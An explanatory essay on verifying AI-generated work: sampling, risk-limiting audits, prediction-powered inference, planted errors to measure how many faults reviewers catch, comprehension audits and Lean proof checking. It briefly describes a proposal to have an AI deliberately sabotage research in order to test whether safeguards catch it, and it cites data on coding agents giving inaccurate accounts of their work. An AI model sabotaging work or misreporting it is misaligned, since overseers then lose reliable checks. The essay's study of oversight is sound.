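Redgrave's main purpose was to compare the team with a generative AI tool on the same documents. Keeling's *Results Are In* reports that the tool reached 88 percent recall and needed about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, against 1,123 hours for the team. Keeling co-wrote the study, and the summary appeared on the website of Relativity, which makes the tool. The tool was less precise than the team: 29 percent of the documents it selected were responsive, compared with 39 percent for the team.

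The expert's judgement was imperfect too. After seeing the AI's reasons for the documents on which they disagreed, the expert changed ten decisions from not responsive to responsive. Cameron calculates in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12 percent. Nobody checked whether the AI's reasoning was correct or merely persuasive, or tested whether it could have led the expert to reverse correct decisions.

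Courts don't always require these checks. In 2025, a judge in the Insulin Pricing litigation rejected sampling only the discarded pile and required the three-part method. But *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 another court declined to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for its AI review without first seeing evidence of a specific deficiency. This requirement protects companies from speculative demands, but the other side may have trouble finding a deficiency without the estimates.

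### Checking an election with 96 ballots

Machines count most paper ballots, and a full recount by hand is slow and expensive. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a cheaper check called a risk-limiting audit, in which officials compare randomly chosen ballots with the machine's readings. They keep drawing ballots until they have strong enough evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop early when the reported winner actually lost.

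For a risk limit of 10 percent, the officials can stop after n ballots if they have found no misreadings and

n ≥ 4.8 / m

where m is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. Suppose 10,000 people vote, and the machine reports 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The lead is 500 votes, so m is 5 percent, and the officials need to check 96 ballots.

The zero-fault bound explains why such a small number is enough. A misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine gives the winner a vote that belonged to the runner-up. To produce a false lead of 500 votes, the machine must have misread at least 250 ballots, or 2.5 percent. At 90 percent confidence instead of 95, the bound is about 2.3/n, so 92 ballots with no misreadings are enough to rule out 2.5 percent. The published rule requires slightly more because it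 also has to work when officials find misreadings.

Each misreading in the winner's favour makes the audit longer. In this election, reviewers would have to check 28 more ballots for a misreading that added one vote to the lead, and 140 more for one that added two. Misreadings that hurt the winner shorten the audit, but by less.

The number of ballots officials need to check depends on how close the race was and hardly at all on how many people voted. If the lead were 1 percent, they would need to check 480 ballots. Officials in Merced, California, checked 198 of 7,120 ballots in 2011, found no discrepancies and confirmed the results of two contests. Lindeman and Stark also describe a method for voting systems that can't report how they read each ballot. They calculate that it could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California with about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots.

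A software company can't expect its samples to be this powerful. The officials only need to know who won, so they can tolerate many misread ballots, and no single misread ballot can shift the lead by more than two votes. The harm from a single faulty code change has no such limit. Officials also have rules for reading each ballot and can fall back on a full count. Even then, they need good evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost any ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that without it, the audit "might be mere theater".

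### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

An AI reviewer can examine all 10,000 changes, but it makes mistakes, and nobody can tell from its verdicts alone how many. People are often better judges but can examine only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses the human judgements to correct the AI's. In its simplest form, the estimate is

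average AI label on all items + average of (human label − AI label) on a random sample

Suppose the company wants to know what share of its changes lack a test they should have. The AI reviewer labels all 10,000 changes and flags 23 percent. Human reviewers then label a random 400. They agree with the AI on 376, but find that it wrongly flagged 16 and missed eight. The AI therefore flagged a net eight too many, or 2 percent of the sample, so the corrected estimate is 21 percent.

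The sample shows how biased the AI is and how much its errors vary, and the error bars account for both. Here the estimate is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The 400 human labels alone would give an estimate of 20 percent, accurate to within 3.9 points. To match the 2.5-point accuracy without the AI, the reviewers would need about 960 labels. At 15 minutes per label, that would take 240 hours instead of 100.

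The correction removes the AI reviewer's average error, so a biased AI reviewer doesn't bias the result. But an unreliable one can widen the error bars, especially when faults are rare. Suppose the AI catches 80 of the week's 100 faulty changes and wrongly flags 200 sound ones. If reviewers label 1,000 random changes without error, their labels alone give the fault rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Adding the AI's labels with the simple formula widens that margin to almost 1 point, because the AI's false alarms add more noise than its correct verdicts remove. PPI++, a later version of the method, gives the AI's labels less weight when they are unreliable.

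*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which a company wants to certify that the share of correct programs from its coding assistant is above some threshold. It combines AI scores with human review of some programs, and argues that a better AI judge reduces the amount of human review needed, but that the judge's remaining errors must still be accounted for. Much of the recent interest comes from researchers who use one language model to grade another's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both cite the 2023 method, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) focuses on small samples, where error bars are easiest to get wrong.

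Some studies collect human labels but don't use them to correct their estimates. In *Between the Commits* (2026), two language models checked about 3,900 statements from coding agents' answers. They found at least one inaccurate statement in 23.0 percent of the answers from Claude and 21.6 percent of those from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A researcher then checked 400 of the models' verdicts and agreed with 93 to 98 percent of them, depending on the type of statement. The paper reports this agreement as a guide to the models' accuracy and leaves their verdicts unchanged. Correcting the error rates would require weighting the human checks, because half of them came from verdicts that reported a problem.

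### When a sample misleads

The results of a sample apply to the system that produced the sampled work. Suppose the company updates its agents late in the week, and the new version writes the last tenth of the changes. A random sample of 300 will contain about 30 of the new version's changes. If all 300 look clean, the limit for the whole week is still 1.7 percent, but the limit for the new version alone is about 17 percent. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers that they may need to repeat the validation if someone updates the model, rewrites its instructions or gives it a substantially different set of documents.

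Faults also tend to cluster, since one misunderstood instruction can spoil everything an agent does that day. A random sample of individual changes is still valid, but reviewers may prefer to read all the changes from a single agent run, because understanding one makes the others faster to review. If they read 30 runs of ten changes each, and the changes in a run are usually either all sound or all faulty, they have in effect made 30 checks instead of 300. Even with perfect detection, the limit is then 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Lindeman and Stark make the same point about elections, where a random sample of 100 ballots can be almost as informative as a random sample of 100 entire precincts.

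Errors that cluster in time are harder to deal with. If an agent works well for months and then goes badly wrong for a day, samples from the good months will accurately reflect its work in those months but give no warning of the bad day.

The correction for missed faults is only as accurate as the value used for d, the detection rate. Naito cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate number of rare targets, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of faults as the agents improve and faults become rarer. If the detection rate fell from 60 to 30 percent, finding no faults in 300 changes would be consistent with a fault rate of up to 3.3 percent instead of 1.7 percent. Reviewers could not detect this drop from the sample itself, and would need known faults in their queue to measure it. If they cannot see a type of fault at all, d is zero for that type, and no number of changes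 that pass review limits how common it could be.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a fault. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with doctoral-level training in statistics judged whether 40 data analyses by AI agents contained major errors, with three people rating each analysis. Their average agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. When reviewers disagree this much, the measured fault rate could depend heavily on who reviews the sample. A larger sample would make each reviewer's estimate more precise but would not resolve their disagreement.

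## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

Suppose the software company's reviewers usually find 12 faults in the 2,000 changes they read each week, and then the number drops to six. The company can't tell why from the review log, which would show six corrections whether the agents had improved or the reviewers had stopped looking closely. If the agents have improved so that only 0.5 percent of changes are faulty, the reviewers are catching six of the ten faults they see, and 44 faults a week reach the company's software. If the agents are no better, the reviewers are catching 30 percent of the faults they see instead of 60, and 94 faults a week reach the software.

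The company has to measure reviewers' detection rate by giving them faults it already knows about. It also needs that rate to estimate how many faults may remain when reviewers find none in a random sample. Making reviewers record more of what they do won't show whether they still catch errors. Bainbridge observed that employers often tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

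### Rare faults are easier to miss

The detection rate may fall because the AI system has improved and makes fewer errors. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task, and varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The paper also lists later experiments that found the same pattern with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

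Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed a cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognising one. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30 percent. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing that they were in a study, and missed 12 percent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed the first time, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

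Besides the frequency of cancer, the session differed from the clinic in that no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made the radiologists less careful. The radiologists also raised slightly more false alarms in the session (27 percent) than in the clinic (20 percent), although that difference could be chance. People seem to demand stronger evidence before they report something they rarely see.

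The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. Players of Airport Scanner, a baggage-screening game, found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some experiments suggest that people stop searching too soon, while *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention. A minimum review time is unlikely to be enough to prevent these misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites experiments in which forcing people to spend longer on a difficult search did not reduce the number of targets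 they missed.

Reading code is different from searching a picture, so these miss rates don't apply directly to code review. But code reviewers also have to decide when to stop looking and whether something odd is worth raising. At the software company, where 1 percent of changes are faulty, reviewers see faults about as rarely as the radiologists saw cancers.

### Planting errors in the review queue

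The mammogram study is an example of how to measure the detection rate with planted errors, known faults that an organisation places in the review queue. The software company could do it as follows:

1. **Make realistic faults.** The company can reuse faults from past incidents or put new ones into sound changes. Each planted change needs a plausible author, description and history. Evans and colleagues had to invent names, dates of birth and requisition numbers for their mammograms.
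2. **Mix them in unannounced.** Reviewers know that the company plants errors, but not when or where. If it adds five a week, faulty changes rise from 20 in 2,000 to 25 in 2,005, or from 1 to about 1.25 percent. Reading the extra changes takes 75 minutes of the team's 500 hours.
3. **Score the answers.** A reviewer gets credit for identifying the planted fault, but not for rejecting the change because of its variable names. The radiologists had to mark where the lesion was. The company should also count false alarms, since reviewers could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.
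4. **Remove the errors before release.** The release system must block every planted change, whatever the reviewer decides. In the hospital, a radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned at that point that the case was a test.
5. **Act on the result.** If the rate has fallen, the company can reduce the reviewers' load, retrain them or have someone reread recent approvals in the riskiest code.

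Suppose that after ten weeks the reviewers have caught 30 of 50 planted errors. The estimated detection rate is 60 percent, and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by luck, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. Roughly two standard errors either side gives a 95 percent range of 46 to 74 percent. The Wilson formula, which is more accurate for small numbers, gives 46 to 72. Of the 20 faults in the changes they read each week, the reviewers therefore catch somewhere between 9 and 14.

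Fifty planted errors are enough to detect a large decline. If reviewers caught only 15 of the next 50, the range would be 19 to 44 percent, well below the old estimate. Smaller declines require many more planted errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 47 percent, about the same proportional drop as in unaided detection in the colonoscopy study, the company would need about 230 before the decline and 230 after it. At five a week, each set would take almost a year. Planting more each week would shorten the test, but reviewers would see errors more often than they normally do, so the test might overstate how many they catch.

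### Weapons that aren't in the bag

For decades, airports have tested X-ray screeners by inserting stored images of bombs, guns or knives into the pictures of passengers' bags, and telling the screeners afterwards that the images were artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this method, called threat image projection. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

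Riz à Porta and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners caught 88 percent of the projected threats. They then asked 51 screeners to judge 600 of these images. The screeners rated 34 percent as showing either a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these defects in 65 percent of the images of loose items in trays, compared with 8 percent of the images of bags.

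Unrealistic images can inflate the score, but only to a limited extent. Even if screeners caught all of the 34 percent that were unrealistic, they must still have caught 54 of the other 66 in every 100 images, or 82 percent. A larger concern is that a real attacker may bring something unlike anything in the image library.

Miss rates in tests with physical objects have varied widely. American screeners missed 13 percent of the government's test objects in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2001), and the authorities have restricted the results since 1997. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate among baggage screeners as high as 95 percent. These tests differ too much in place, date and method to show how far projection overstates performance, but they do show that an airport shouldn't assume its screeners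 will catch real weapons as often as projected ones.

### Can planted errors improve detection?

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. A target appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary trials. When the researchers scattered 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary trials and gave feedback on them, students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, with no rise in false alarms.

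In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that this happened because planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes. A company that plants only leaked passwords may therefore train its reviewers to look for passwords without making them better at noticing a wrong currency.

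Chen and Howe compared planted targets with a second reader, at the same total workload. In the planted-target condition, each image had one reader instead of two, and planted targets filled the time saved. This raised the share of images containing a target from 4 percent to 44 percent. The readers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell a target from background was about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to propose a clinical trial but advised against one. Their participants were volunteers looking at artificial images, so radiologists might have done better.

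The share of planted errors also matters. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, one trial in six contained a planted target. If the software company did the same, its reviewers would spend 83 of their 500 hours on planted changes and have time for only 1,667 real ones, containing about 17 faults. To catch 12 faults, as they would without planted changes, they would have to raise their detection rate from 60 to 72 percent. In two of the later experiments, the gain was between 5 and 8 points. With a gain of that size, they would catch about 11, so the company would do better to plant only a few errors for measurement and have reviewers spend the rest of their time on real changes.

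### When planted errors mislead

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because whoever plants a fault has to understand it first. Including faults from past incidents helps, since a reviewer has already missed them. But a test with only past faults would be too hard and would understate the detection rate. Evans and colleagues used both cancers that radiologists had found at screening and cancers visible in hindsight on mammograms originally read as normal.

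A company should also report results by type of error, although this requires planting more errors. If it plants ten errors of one type and reviewers catch six, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate is 31 to 83 percent. Planted errors cannot provide an estimate for types of error that nobody has thought of.

Reviewers may learn to recognize planted errors, as some airport screeners have. To make this harder, the company can have the agents that write its real changes also write the faulty ones, submit them through the usual tools, and use each one only once. It can also occasionally ask reviewers to guess which changes were planted. If they guess better than chance, the measured catch rate is probably too high.

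Bainbridge warned that people may lose trust in a system that seems to fail more often than it does. Five planted errors a week raise the apparent failure rate only slightly, and the company can tell reviewers soon afterwards which errors were planted so that they don't blame the agents. Her warning would matter more if one change in six were a test.

The risk of misuse is harder to rule out, because a manager who has reviewers' scores may use them to decide whom to fire. Fifty planted errors among 20 reviewers is only two or three each. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors will miss three in a row about 6 percent of the time. If all 20 reviewers saw three errors each, at least one would probably miss all three by chance. Measuring each person as precisely as the team would take 1,000 planted errors, or nearly four years at five a week. The company should therefore judge the team rather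 than individuals, and agree with the reviewers beforehand how it will use the results. The radiologists in the mammogram study had all given written consent.

AI companies could run a similar test to see whether deliberate sabotage is caught. Bodkin and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which an organisation directs an AI system to subvert the organisation's research and checks whether its safeguards detect the attempt. The proposal mostly concerns automated safeguards, but organisations could test human reviewers the same way.

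### Estimating what two reviewers missed

An organisation can also estimate the number of missed faults without planting any. Two reviewers read the same work separately and then compare their lists. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The first reviewer has caught six of the second reviewer's ten, which suggests a detection rate of 60 percent. If 12 faults are 60 percent of the total, the total is

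12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Between them, the reviewers found 16 different faults, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, so that a fault one of them missed is no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose the work contains ten more faults that only someone who knows the payment system could recognise, and neither reviewer knows it. Their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30. When reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the method underestimates the total.

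*Errors in visual search* found that people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look would often help. When targets were harder to see, people were more likely to miss the same ones consistently, so looking again would help less. Chen and Howe likewise cite research in which a second person tended to miss the same rare targets as the first.

Because the numbers are small, the total in this example could be anywhere from 16, the number already found, to about 25, even if the reviewers are independent. Double reading has the advantage of using real faults instead of planted ones, but it takes a long time when faults are rare. The company's reviewers have to read about 2,000 random changes to encounter 20 faults, so a second reading would take another 500 hours, compared with 12.5 hours to read 50 planted errors. Double reading is more practical for changes that a risk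 score has flagged, where 333 changes contain about 20 faults and a second reading takes 83 hours.

### Asking people to explain the work

Planted errors suit separate items better than a large product whose parts depend on one another. For such products, Bodkin and colleagues proposed "comprehension audits" in October 2026, which directly test whether people understand the work. They designed the audits for companies that use AI agents to build more advanced AI, and they quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

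The audit examines one substantial piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are responsible for all of it, even if agents wrote every line. Independent auditors with expert knowledge choose the work, sometimes at random, and study it before telling the team. They then call a meeting with too little notice for anyone to prepare.

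The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what happened during the experiments. Team members may use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The team must know the design, code and process thoroughly and be reasonably familiar with the results. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

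The auditors can pass the team, pass it on the condition that it fixes gaps by a deadline, or fail it. A failure pauses the release of any system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team shows that it has closed the gap. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals aren't supposed to be punished for a bad result, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

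Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example, which an AI model drafted and they edited. A team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically promotes the best model. The team leader says the software leaves out any run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so the software could promote a model from an unfinished run. Nobody in the room knows whether it ever has. The team fails, even though a person had reviewed every change and all automated tests had passed.

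In a second fictional case, an engineer reran a test after a strange result and reported the new figure without finding the cause. The engineer can describe the possible causes and admits having no good reason for discarding the first result. The auditors criticise the analysis but pass the team because the engineer understands what happened. A pass is therefore evidence that people understand their work, but it doesn't show that the work is correct.

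If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, 45 audits have just a 90 percent chance, so auditors also need to look for warning signs.

### Reviews in open-source AI projects

To see whether such signs exist, Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organisations with public AI projects. They separated accounts that had 300 or more pull requests accepted in any quarter of the study, which they take as a sign of automated submission. The comment figures below cover only pull requests that a person reviewed:

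| Pull requests from | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

For ordinary accounts without detected AI use, people reviewed about the same share of pull requests as before, so a company that tracked only that share would have missed the decline in comments. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code.

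Much of the drop in human review for high-volume accounts comes from changes in which projects were in the data. In projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44 percent of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026. Weighting projects by their number of regular contributors also removes the gap between work with and without detected AI use. None of the figures measures understanding, and Bodkin and colleagues would use them only to decide where to audit.

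### What audits can take over from manual practice

No company has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. The pilot would test whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90 percent of the time. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the audits found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to expose the gaps. Auditors could check whether the audits can detect gaps by questioning volunteers about work they had accepted without reading, a test similar to planting an error.

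It is also unclear whether auditors can be independent. Few organisations have the expertise to audit a leading AI company, and those that do need its permission and often its money. Bodkin and colleagues doubt that audits this demanding would scale easily to ordinary software firms.

The evidence that using AI can weaken people's skills is stronger than the evidence that audits would help. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. They also cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. The prospect of an audit might similarly make staff more careful, even those the auditors never question.

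An audit checks whether staff have the knowledge that manual rotation is meant to preserve, without anyone redoing the work by hand. An audit is therefore possible even for a codebase written by thousands of agents, where asking how prices reach the customer's bill could expose a mix-up of cents and euros. It also takes much less staff time. A 90-minute meeting of four people uses six staff hours, while one day of manual work a week for each of the software company's 20 reviewers uses 160.

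People who fail an examination still have to learn the programming skills they lack, and Mitchell and colleagues may be right that some of them will need regular unaided work to do so. Explaining a system one helped to build is also a different skill from spotting a fault in an unfamiliar change, so a company that runs audits would still need to plant errors to measure how often its reviewers catch them.

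## Checks that a program can run

Programs can catch many faults before they reach a reviewer. One way is to check each output against a specification, which is an explicit statement of what a correct output must satisfy. A program can check all 10,000 of the software company's weekly changes this way, while people check the specification instead of the changes.

Suppose automated checks stop half of the week's 100 faults, and the agents repair those changes. If reviewers read as much as before, 44 faults get through instead of 88. To do as well by reading alone, the company would need about 93 reviewers instead of 20. Programs would probably catch the easier faults and leave the harder ones, but even if reviewers caught only 40 percent of the remaining faults they saw, 46 would get through.

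### Five ways to check a sorting function

Suppose an agent writes a function to sort numbers in ascending order. The function correctly turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, but it drops repeated numbers, so it turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. If a shop sorted its payments with this function, two €20 sales would appear as one.

| Check | What a pass guarantees | Can the faulty function pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Format or type check | The output is a list of numbers | Yes |
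| Tests on chosen inputs | The answers are right for those inputs | Yes, if no test repeats a number |
| Tests on generated inputs | The output had the stated properties every time | Yes, if the properties or inputs are poor |
| Comparison with an independent implementation | Both programs gave the same answers | Yes, if both drop repeats or no input has any |
| Formal proof | The output has the stated properties for every possible list | Only if the properties are incomplete |

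A type check does little for sorting, but it can eliminate other faults, such as the shop's mix-up of cents and euros. If programmers give the two units different types, the compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, rejects any code that mixes them, so nobody has to search 50 million pairs of changes for the mismatch.

Tests on chosen inputs depend on somebody thinking of the right case. A programmer who forgot about repeated numbers when writing the function may forget them again when writing the tests, and so may an agent that writes both.

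In property-based testing, a program generates the inputs, and people state what must be true of every output. For a sorting function, one such property is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A faulty function can pass that test, for example by always returning an empty list, so people also need to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

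The choice of inputs still matters. If the program generates lists of ten numbers between one and a million, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, so 1,000 lists have a 4 percent chance of exposing the fault. If the numbers lie between one and ten, nearly every list exposes it. When all 1,000 lists pass, the rule for clean samples puts the failure rate below about 0.3 percent, but only for lists generated the same way.

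Comparing the AI's output with that of an independent implementation suits a company that is replacing an old system, because the old system supplies the expected answers. It is less useful for a new feature, which has nothing to compare with.

A formal proof that a sorting function is correct covers every possible list, including those that nobody would think to test. But if the specification requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list can be proved correct. A proof based on an incomplete specification can therefore be less useful than a single test on a non-empty list, which would expose the error.

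### How a program checked the Navier–Stokes proof

Checks of this kind work best in mathematics, where the statement of a theorem is a complete specification for its proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, after 88 hours of work, about 10,000 AI agents proved that this can happen, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

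The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word). A person reading 300 words a minute would need roughly 2,700 years of full-time work to read them all. Nobody needs to do this, because the agents' false starts don't matter if the final proof is right.

Another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant whose kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. According to lecture notes from MIT, people need to trust only the kernel. They can treat everything else, including the language model that wrote the proof, as an untrusted search for a proof the kernel will accept.

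A person still has to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind the proof. OpenAI's theorem, for instance, is about a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. The theorem settles the prize problem as officially posed, but a reader who saw only a headline might think the proof also covered a fluid with no outside force.

A proof's assumptions matter because anyone can prove a theorem in one line by adding the theorem itself as an axiom. Lean also lets programmers write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Comparator, a tool available on Lean's package site, guards against both by checking a submitted proof against a fixed statement and a list of permitted axioms.

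OpenAI took its formal statement from a public collection of 7,559 statements and changed only technical details such as notation, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the collection. The people who wrote the statement therefore couldn't have shaped it to fit the proof. An earlier claim about the same problem relied on a formal statement that Tomas Skrivan thought was wrong, as he said in a January discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), where Lean users exchange messages.

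### How much people still have to read

The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line of Lean, but the proof that Anthropic's AI generated has 13 million lines. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need 65,000 hours to finish it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes running out of memory while trying to check the proof, then borrowing a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory from Anthropic.

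Some statements are too long to check quickly. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has over 100,000 definitions that people have already reviewed, but newer subjects need more. Xena reports that the statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Checking them at the pace of code review would take 28 hours, but it would probably take much longer because definitions are dense.

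Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification of finite simple groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a mistaken definition could easily have made it false.

A reader also has to check that the formal statement matches the accompanying paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the results. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

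### When the formal statement is wrong

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than two. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove the false statement.

A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, constructed one deliberately from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Instead of requiring that two primes p and q add up to n, the misleading version in effect requires

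(p + q) − n = 0

The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even n from 6 upwards. For example, when n = 20, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it proves the statement as written. But 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested.

A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a theorem that a number is odd if it is prime and equal to 4. Lean accepts a proof because 4 is not prime, so the theorem has no counterexample.

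Such mistakes are common enough that even careful projects have to check for them. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics. When they audited 100 statements, they found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of those were still at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended, so a valid proof of one of those three would be the most misleading.

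*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automated checks on about 10,000 statements from five sets of test problems for AI provers. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and certified 398 defects, such as a theorem with a counterexample or with conditions that nothing could meet. Many statements appear in several versions of the same set, so these numbers aren't an error rate. The checks also can't determine whether a sensible-looking statement is the one its writer intended.

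People can test a specification much as they test reviewers, by giving it known errors. For the sorting function, they could check that the specification rejects an empty output list and one with its repeats removed. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are small tests and supporting results that help show whether definitions behave as expected. The maintainers also have an AI prover try to prove and disprove the conjectures, and most of its successes reveal a mistake in the statement.

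### A correct theorem with a different proof

A successful Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the AI that translates it into Lean may repair or replace the argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a short proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but the proof deliberately factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors.

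Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. To bound one quantity, the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version uses five and so proves a weaker intermediate result. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

An engineer who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but a mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate estimate from the paper has to check whether the Lean proof establishes that estimate or a weaker one. Mathematicians also want to know why a result is true. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that answers aren't the main purpose of mathematics, and that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know next.

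Mathematicians took many results on trust even before AI. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can personally verify every result needed for new work, so they tend to rely on people and journals they know. A Lean proof of a well-checked statement is better evidence that a theorem is true than a journal's reputation is.

### When the checker has a fault

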